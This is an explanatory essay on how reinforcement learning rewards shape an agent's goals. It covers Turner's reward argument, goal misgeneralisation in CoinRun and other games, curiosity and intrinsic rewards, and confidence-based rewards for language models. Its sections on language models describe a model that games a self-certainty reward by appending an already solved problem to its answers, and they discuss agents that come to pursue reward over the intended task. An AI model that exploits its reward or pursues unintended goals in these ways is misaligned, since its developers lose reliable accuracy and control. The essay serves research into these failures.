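The reward is again not an input to the policy. It only sets the size of each change, and a baseline can reverse the direction. The same reward of 1 makes A more probable without a baseline and less probable with a baseline of 1.5. The reward alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the resulting policy will favour an action.

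The order of events matters too. Suppose A and B both bring a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. If the policy happens to draw A three times in a row, its probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.82, then 0.87. The policy now strongly favours A even though the rewards are equal, and it would have favoured B if the first three draws had been B. Even if B's reward were 100 instead of 1, the same three draws of A would leave only a 13 per cent chance of drawing B next.

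Engineers have ways to reduce this problem. With a baseline of 1, a reward of 1 would change nothing, because it is no better than expected. Algorithms can also reward the policy for keeping its choices varied, and enough exploration would soon uncover the reward of 100 in an environment this small. In a large environment, however, the policy never tries most possible courses of action during training, so their rewards have no effect on it.

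### A ranking that moves

The gap between the scores of A and B can serve as a crude measure of preference. In the example, it grows from 0 to 1, then to about 1.5, then to 1.9. To attribute a utility function to this policy, we would need a new one after every update. This fits poorly with the idea of a fixed utility function that governs a system from the start of training. It also differs from Omohundro's picture of an agent that protects its goals from change. The policy affects the updates only through the actions it happens to take.

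A defender of the utility view can rightly point out that once developers stop training, the weights stay fixed, and so does whatever ranking they produce. But it is still unclear how unified that ranking will be across the vast number of situations a real network faces, because an update in one situation affects behaviour in another only through the weights that both use.

Turner expects that, at least early on and midway through training, even advanced systems will consist largely of rules of thumb that particular contexts activate, not one line of reasoning about a single objective. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot for picking up litter in kitchens and for moving quickly through corridors. It might walk past litter in a corridor. We could write down a utility function that values litter differently in different rooms, but the function would just describe where the robot received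 its rewards. It would do little to help us predict how the robot would treat litter in a garden.

### Turner's argument about reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and receive no reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward in this sense.

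He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are presumably about rubbish, bins and how to move an arm. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but nothing in it yet favours doing so, because training has not strengthened computations about obtaining reward. A robot that cared about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it might make the robot care about buttons.

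This last step uses an idea from the opposing view. A robot that foresees and avoids a change in its values has a goal and is protecting it, much as Omohundro described. Turner's argument is therefore more about what trained systems pursue than whether they pursue anything.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain place, and the only red object is there, training also selects for reaching that place and for reaching red objects. In those training situations, selection doesn't favour an agent that aims at reward over one that aims at the place or at red objects.

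He also considers the proofs that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest return. Some of these proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation. A person who met this condition would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, if cocaine were rewarding enough. Real learners don't explore like this, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

Christiano disagrees, arguing that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select the first policy. Byrnes answers that reward and task completion may coincide in the early examples, and that a system which has come to favour completing the task might then avoid experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, finds that reply less plausible if small differences between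 reward and task are everywhere, as when human raters give the rewards, because a system that considers what the raters will think can then almost always get slightly more reward.

Which side is right depends largely on how often the reward and the task diverge in the training data. Turner's reply about selection is sound if they never do. If they diverge often, training steadily pushes the policy towards whatever earns the reward, though other factors, such as which policies are simpler to learn, could still outweigh a small push.

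Turner also claims that reward is a schedule for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others, not a kind of utility. He points to reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress so that a system learns faster. A designer who gives a robot points for approaching a door doesn't think approaching doors is good in itself.

### Systems that plan

The argument is least convincing for systems that search through possible futures. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses a move by simulating many continuations. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. When a simulated game ends, the search scores it as a win, loss or draw, using the same scores that the program receives in training. MuZero, its successor, doesn't need the rules of the game. It learns a model that predicts, among other things, the reward for each action, and it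 searches for actions that lead to a high predicted return.

Critics of Turner's argument say that game-playing programs that use search do have reward as their target. If the search finds that capturing a piece loses the game, the program doesn't make the capture, even if captures often preceded wins in training. Go programs that are ahead often play safe moves that shrink their lead, because they are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin. A policy made up of reinforced habits would have more trouble dropping a habit as soon as it stopped leading to reward.

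One could argue in Turner's defence that reinforcement also produced the network's estimates, so a short search that relies on them could steer towards something that merely accompanied winning in the past. But a longer search depends less on the estimates, because more of the simulated games reach a real result.

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy gradients, which train a policy directly without building a model of what its actions lead to. This narrowed the essay considerably, since it had originally suggested that its main lessons applied more widely. Language models are hard to place under this restriction, because a model can be trained with policy gradients but may still write out and compare several plans before it acts. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained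 language model, and he later accepted that such a model could already have thoughts about reward, which training could then strengthen.

Planning doesn't guarantee that a system pursues the reward its designers specified, either. MuZero searches over its own predictions of reward, and these can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### The coin at the end of the level

In a paper first posted in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022, Langosco and colleagues ran experimental versions of the imaginary maze with the red door. They studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but gets little reward because it seems to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that acts incompetently in the new environment has a capability failure instead.

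Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

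An agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident, which makes the scores harder to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with the same amount of training, found that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference is small enough that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a hypothetical one that couldn't see the coin, and found that theirs missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

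When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in testing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. In the follow-up paper, an agent continued to learn in the test levels without any information about reward. It turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

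Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner.
- Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- A third agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

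These agents behave as though they have goals, so they are better evidence that a system's goal can differ from its reward than that it has no goal. A further test on the CoinRun agent complicates this conclusion. PPO trains a policy, the "actor", together with a value function, the "critic". In the test, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

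They then made the end wall permeable. If the agent had been maximising the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, where they were highest. Instead it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy behaved as if its goal was to move right, the critic gave the highest value to touching the wall, and the reward was for the coin. It is hard to say which of these would be the agent's utility function. The policy is the obvious candidate because it chooses the actions, but the critic was the only part of the agent that explicitly assigned values to situations, and it had no influence on what the agent did in the test. A planning system built around this critic would presumably have stopped at the wall, so adding search would have replaced one mistaken goal with another.

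Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a mistaken goal from incompetence. They ask whether a system's path through an environment is more probable if the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward function or a "device" following a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, against 0.07 for mostly random paths. The researchers wrote the rules that generated these paths, so the test shows the measure works on clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

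*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such failures. It proves that if two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, training may return a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof assumes that training could return any capable agent that does well in the training situations. Real algorithms favour some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't show how often they will favour the wrong one. The coin is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how a current system could come to have goals that its developers did not intend.

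### Goals that survive further training

Developers now usually train an advanced system in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an earlier goal when the objective changes, using small networks that moved around 8-by-8 mazes. Each network got a reward of 1 for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object each. Another 96 went through a second stage of 3 million steps, in most cases with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young then put 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and counted which object each agent reached first over 100 attempts.

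After the second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their original goal, even when those features had no part in the new one. If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agents' attraction to it, and they learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a certain level. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and the level is 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. When training moves on to a black cross, "cross" already supplies 1 of the required 2, so "cross" and "black" gain only 0.5 each. The agent ends up valuing red at 1 and black at 0.5, so it will tend to choose a red ring over a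 black one. If the two training stages were reversed, it would tend to choose the black ring.

The agents' preferences here clearly depend on the history of training and not only on its objectives. But the order of the stages had a fairly modest effect overall. A version of the model that left out the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full one, while a version that used only the last stage did worse.

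The same experiments also provide some support for the utility view. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73 per cent of the time. Training did not require this, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement leaves only unrelated habits.

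The scores are weaker than an expected utility maximiser's utility function, though. They predict probabilities, so an agent whose scores for two objects differ by 1 would reach the lower-scoring one first about 27 per cent of the time. They also cover only one kind of choice in one kind of maze, and Brown and Young tested a single network design, with one training run for each sequence of goals. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues chose the yellow gem over the red line. The goal an agent learns may therefore depend on details of its design and environment that nobody would think to include in a description of its objective.

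### Rewards that mix means with ends

The rewards discussed so far were correct, but designers often specify rewards that don't accurately reflect what they want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

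Common methods of learning a reward function from people's choices tend to mistake how useful a state is for how good it is in itself. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the reward function is fitted as if the choice depended only on the rewards within each clip. But people also prefer a clip that leaves the agent in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single steps, and the data are plentiful and varied enough, the learned reward for a state will equal its value (the future reward it leads to) plus a constant.

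A small error of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent moves between a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a reward of 20. The goal always leads back to the common state, where the agent has to wait a long time before it can reach the intermediate state again. If the wait averages 15 steps, a full cycle takes 17 steps, and the best policy earns (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12 per step. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

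The intermediate state leads straight to the goal, so its value is high, about 16.8 if the common state counts as 0. If the reward function is 87 per cent true reward and 13 per cent value, the intermediate state has a reward of 0.87 × (−1) + 0.13 × 16.8, or about 1.31, which the agent can collect on every step by staying put. Moving on to the goal and round again yields only about 1.24 per step. An agent that maximises this slightly mistaken reward will stay in the intermediate state and never reach the goal.

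Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in earlier experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, and a reward function learned from human feedback gave it a high score near the top. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They expect the problem wherever an agent can visit a high-reward state only rarely but can easily linger in a promising one. Their theorem assumes that the reward function is an exact mixture of reward and value, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

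The finding supports Turner's claim that we shouldn't read a reward function as a statement of what its designers value. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that trained agents won't aim at reward, because the theorem describes an agent that maximises the faulty reward. The agent on the ladder may have been maximising its learned reward, or it may have been repeating a behaviour that training had strengthened each time it reached the top rung. An experimenter could tell these apart by freezing the weights and turning off the reward near the top of the ladder. An agent that planned with an up-to-date prediction of reward would then climb down, whereas one acting from reinforced habit would stay where it was.

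## Curiosity and other rewards an agent generates for itself

The rewards in the earlier examples were nearly all extrinsic. Engineers took the idea of intrinsic reward from psychology, where it grew out of doubts about the theory that animals act only to meet bodily needs.

### Rats, monkeys and paid puzzles

Singh, Lewis and colleagues write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour either to primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, or to things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. On this theory, an animal repeats actions that have reduced a drive.

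In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a result that was hard to reconcile with such theories. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. The third group made many errors at first, but within a day or two of finding food it did as well as the group that had found food from the start. Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the layout without reward and used the knowledge once they had a reason to. Other laboratories got mixed results over the next two decades. Critics pointed out that even the rats that never found food improved a little, perhaps because leaving the maze was itself a reward.

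Tolman's rats still needed food before they showed what they knew, so the experiment reveals more about learning than about motivation. Harry Harlow's work with rhesus monkeys is better evidence that animals do some things for their own sake. In a 1950 paper, Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Singh and colleagues trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to that paper. In other experiments, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and some crossed electrified grids to reach new places.

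A supporter of Hull could reply that the animals had learned to like exploring because it had led to food in the past. But a reward learned this way loses its power unless food still sometimes follows it, and exploration kept its power without any food. Children also begin to explore too soon after birth to have learned it this way.

In 1971 Edward Deci tested whether payment affects this sort of interest. He had 24 students work over three sessions on a puzzle whose pieces fit together into many shapes. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. Each session included an eight-minute break when he left the room, and an observer recorded how long each student kept working on the puzzle when they could have read a magazine. The paid students spent about 50 seconds less on it in the third break than in the first, while the unpaid students spent about 28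 seconds more.

With only twelve students in each group, this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 later experiments and found that rewards did not reduce interest overall. But in 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 and found that expected prizes and payments did reduce it, whereas praise tended to increase it. The effect of a reward therefore seems to depend on what kind it is and how people receive it.

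Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) illustrate this with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for a good grade. Only the first is intrinsically motivated. They add that a motivation can be internal without being intrinsic. Hunger arises inside an animal, but a hungry animal looks for food because of what the food will do for it.

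The definition needs some changes to apply to a machine, since a program may not feel satisfaction. Aubret and colleagues use a criterion from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on how pieces of information compare, regardless of what they mean. A reward for surprise meets this criterion because it doesn't depend on whether the surprise is a monster or a door.

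### Novelty, surprise and progress

The simplest curiosity reward counts visits. The agent keeps a tally N(s) of how often it has been in each situation s and receives a bonus of

r = 1/√N(s).

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, which rewards the agent for going where it has rarely been. This works on a small grid, but in a video game the exact same image may never appear twice, so every count would stay at 1. Designers then need a way to estimate how similar a new image is to earlier ones.

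Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different reward in 1991. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and its reward is the size of the error:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖².

An agent that maximises this reward goes wherever its model is poor. As the model improves there, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. Schmidhuber saw that rewarding error alone would also attract an agent to noise, so he proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead.

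Deepak Pathak and colleagues adapted prediction error to video games in 2017. A model that predicts every pixel will make large errors about leaves blowing in the wind, which have nothing to do with the agent. They therefore trained a network to identify the agent's action from the images before and after it. This task requires the network to represent only what the agent's actions affect, so they measured the prediction error in that representation instead of in pixels.

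In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, a method that generates a reward without predicting the future. They gave one network random weights and never trained it. A second network learned to reproduce the first one's output on the images the agent encountered, and the difference between the two outputs was the reward. The second network copies the first accurately on familiar images and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the difference is a rough measure of novelty.

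They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game with the ladder and the key, where an agent that acts at random almost never scores a point. Without using human demonstrations, their agent averaged 8,152 points, against about 4,750 for an average human player. Another approach, Go-Explore, later passed 40,000 by returning to promising places it had already found and exploring from there.

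Oudeyer and Kaplan developed Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Their agent receives the amount by which its average prediction error has recently fallen:

r = earlier error − current error.

They tried this on a robot dog that sat on a baby's play mat among objects it could bite, hit or look at. The robot tended to begin with activities that were easy to predict and move on to harder ones, although nobody had programmed that order.

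### A screen that shows coin flips

Rewarding prediction error and rewarding learning progress can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent can watch either of two screens. One alternates between heads and tails, and the other shows fair coin flips. The agent's model outputs a probability of heads, and its error is the squared difference between this probability and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

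The model's best prediction for the coin is a probability of 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5², or 0.25, on every flip. For the alternating screen, suppose the probability the model assigns to the correct next picture rises from 0.5 to 1, increasing by 0.1 with each spell of watching.

| Spells of watching | Error, alternating screen | Progress, alternating screen | Error, coin flips | Progress, coin flips |
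|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that seeks prediction error will soon prefer the coin flips and watch them forever, because nothing it learns can reduce the reward. If it seeks learning progress instead, it will watch the alternating screen until it has learned the pattern, and then watch neither.

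Learning progress is harder to measure in practice than it looks here. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, its squared error is 0.16 when the coin lands heads and 0.36 when it lands tails. A run of tails followed by a run of heads will look like progress, although the model has learned nothing. The agent can average over more flips, but it will take longer to detect real progress. It also has to compare errors from the same activity, or turning from the coin to a blank wall would count as a large improvement. Oudeyer and Kaplan dealt with this by having their robot divide its experiences into groups and track the error in each.

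If the reward is based on a visit count instead, both pictures of the coin soon become familiar and the bonus fades. The bonus from random network distillation also fades, because the agent only has to learn the untrained network's output for two images, not which of them comes next. Both rewards are more vulnerable to a screen of random static, where no image repeats. Pathak's representation should exclude the screen if the agent can't affect it, but this protection would fail if the agent had a remote control. Burda, Pathak and others demonstrated the problem in 2018 by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned much more slowly to reach the end of the maze.

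Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that every reward based on information has traps of this kind and that changing the agent alone will probably not remove them. For example, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. Belikov proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and the agent's movements would become unreliable when its energy ran low, so it would have to leave the screen from time to time to recharge. People who enjoy video games usually stop to eat, which is consistent with this idea, but it is a proposal for experiments.

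### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues ask where an internal reward should come from. Their answer, the optimal reward framework, separates the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which a designer, or evolution, judges the agent's whole life. The best reward function is the one that produces the fittest agent:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is the history of an agent that spends its life learning from reward function r in an environment drawn at random from some set, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and histories. The search has two levels. The agent learns how to get reward during its life, without needing to know what F is, and an outer search compares many reward functions by the average fitness of the histories they produce.

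In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat in that step or the food escapes. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. They tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

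When food was available throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave a high reward for having just eaten (0.7 or 0.3, depending on the boxes). It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. The best reward function based only on eating gave 0.7 for having just eaten and −0.005 the rest of the time.

The agent that learned only from eating mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. The agent that was also rewarded for opening boxes ran back and forth between them, which takes fewer than ten steps on average, and it ate more. Some reward functions made the agent open both boxes even more often, but it then spent too little time eating.

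In another version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes held no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes. An agent that learned from it spent the first half finding out where the boxes were and how to reach them, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared.

The second experiment shows more clearly how badly the fitness measure can do as a reward. A simulated bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid made up of three corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same square. It learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, but the model predicts only from what the bird can see now, ignoring which corridors it has just searched.

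Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that square. The bird earns 0 for repeating an action after one step, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. They searched for the best weights on the two rewards.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
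|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that learned only from eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it tended to get stuck. With the reward for neglected actions, the bird kept searching one corridor after another, even though its model was just as wrong.

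These results depend partly on how Singh and colleagues set up the search. They included the reward for neglected actions because they expected it to help, so the experiment shows that a search can select such a reward, but not that it would produce one that wasn't supplied. They also require the fitness measure to be one of the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse than the fitness measure. But neither choice explains the size of the difference in the second experiment.

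Internal rewards help agents because agents are limited. Singh and colleagues say that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy could learn from a simple fitness reward. Most agents have short lives and see only part of their surroundings, so they benefit from rewards for things that usually lead to fitness later. These rewards can permanently change which policy is best for the agent, unlike the shaping rewards that designers add to speed up learning.

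Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Eating has a fairly direct connection with reproductive success and play has a distant one, but both are only means to it. This complicates the idea that a system's training objective must also be its goal. Even an agent that maximised its reward perfectly might be maximising something different from what its designer measured, and the designer might have arranged this deliberately. (Whether such an agent still counts as a utility maximiser is a separate question.)

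### Language models that learn from their own confidence

Developers have recently tried internal rewards on language models. They usually train a model to reason by rewarding it when its final answer matches a known solution or its code passes a set of tests. These solutions and tests are expensive to prepare, and for some problems nobody has them.

Some researchers have applied the idea of curiosity to language models. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for answers that are improbable under the model, as measured by the negative average log-probability of their tokens. The bonus can't exceed a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward, so an answer that earns no ordinary reward gets no bonus, however improbable it is. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical representations of the model's reasoning.

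Other methods instead reward the model for confident answers. One uses the same quantity as *CDE* with its sign reversed, so it rewards more probable answers. Both count as internal rewards, so we can infer little from that label about the behaviour a reward encourages.

The best-known method of this kind is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained on a model's "self-certainty". At each token, this measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token in the vocabulary V as equally likely:

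self-certainty = −(1/|V|) × Σ ln(|V| × p(token)).

The reward is the average over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of only "yes" and "no", probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score rises without limit as the model approaches certainty, and it is the same whichever word the model favours. In the earlier example, where the next word was "yes" 70 per cent of the time, log loss was lowest when the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.7. Self-certainty has no such optimum, because it does not depend on what is true.

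Zhao and colleagues had a model write seven answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer's confidence score with the group's average and made the more confident answers more likely. Zhao and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO in the usual way, rewarding correct answers. The table gives the percentage scores of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about 3 billion weights.

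| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 37.7 | 40.3 | 37.9 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well in mathematics and better on code, which was not part of the training. It made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro. Zhao and colleagues think the model learned to write out more of its reasoning, because this made it more confident in what followed.

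*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states two conditions for a model to improve without any information about which answers are right. The model must already give reasonable probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with being correct. Training then makes the model do more consistently what it could already do some of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the mathematics for a related reward, which the model gets whenever its answer agrees with the majority of its own answers. Suppose the majority answer has probability p. If training ran to its optimum against this fixed reward, the new probability would be

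p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving only that answer. The formula is the same when the answer is wrong.

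They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its original answer. It switched from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. But when they trained the model on problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Its confidence happened to be a better guide to the right answer on those two.

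### How confidence rewards fail

When Zhao and colleagues calculated self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This easy addition raised the average self-certainty score, but accuracy on the real problems collapsed.

The trick did not appear when they calculated the score with the current version of the model, and they concluded that doing so prevents the model from exploiting the reward. Later work suggests that it only delays the problem. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that models trained on internal signals first improve and then decline, as they go from too little confidence to too much. When they tested five such rewards under many settings, He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in nearly all of them. Even with the most stable settings, performance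 collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training data.

The rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the total probability of an answer favoured short answers, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while for a hundred it is about 0.00003. Rewards for low average entropy led the model to repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the data, which may be why they looked safe in shorter experiments. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports that confidence rewards in creative writing push models towards formulaic text with less variety.

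Lu, Yang and colleagues published the most recent results in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* in October 2026. When they continued training with Intuitor's reward, self-certainty rose in two of their three models while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. They suspected that averaging over each answer hid differences between its tokens. When they rewarded only the most confident tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly but later dropped sharply. The model kept more of its early gains when they rewarded only the least confident tenth.

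The paper's own method, SIF, ranks the tokens in each answer by confidence and compares answers at several points in the ranking. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins enough of these comparisons against at least three quarters of the other answers, and 0 otherwise. Extreme confidence in a few tokens therefore can't increase an answer's reward.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy over twelve tests rose from 24.0 to 39.2 per cent by the end of training. Intuitor reached 34.5 per cent at its best point, and training on correct answers reached 36.1. On a Llama model, accuracy rose only from 24.7 to 26.2 per cent, while training on correct answers reached 27.6. All three models were small, with at most about 3 billion weights.

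SIF still rewards confidence without checking whether an answer is right, so it can reward a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently. He et al. think rewards from outside the model are more promising for long training runs, provided they don't depend on human labels. Running a program or checking a formal proof is often much easier than writing it, and a proof checker applies the same rules however confident the model becomes.

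## Agents with no task reward: empowerment, path occupancy and active inference

Curiosity rewards usually help an agent learn some task, and most of them fade as the agent's surroundings become familiar. Some researchers have instead tried to derive all of an agent's behaviour from a general principle, with no task reward. The best-known proposals are empowerment, path occupancy and active inference.

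### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain that the aim was to find what connects drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang and keeping a healthy blood sugar level. They answer that each gives an organism more control over its surroundings. They also cite experiments in which people with little empowerment in a control task felt frustrated, and people with more performed better.

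A curiosity reward depends on what an agent has already learned. Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do from its current state s, so it gives the agent a reason to act even when there is nothing left to learn. The formula is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the observation that follows it, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the observation would reveal about the actions:

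I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

H(S′) is the entropy of the observation, and H(S′|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the actions. The difference is large when the agent has many actions that each reliably lead to a different observation. If observations were random regardless of the agent's actions, the two entropies would be equal and the agent would have no empowerment, however varied its observations were.

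Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and a move into a wall has no effect. From the centre it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Beside one wall it can reach four cells, or 2 bits. In a corner it can reach three, or about 1.58 bits.

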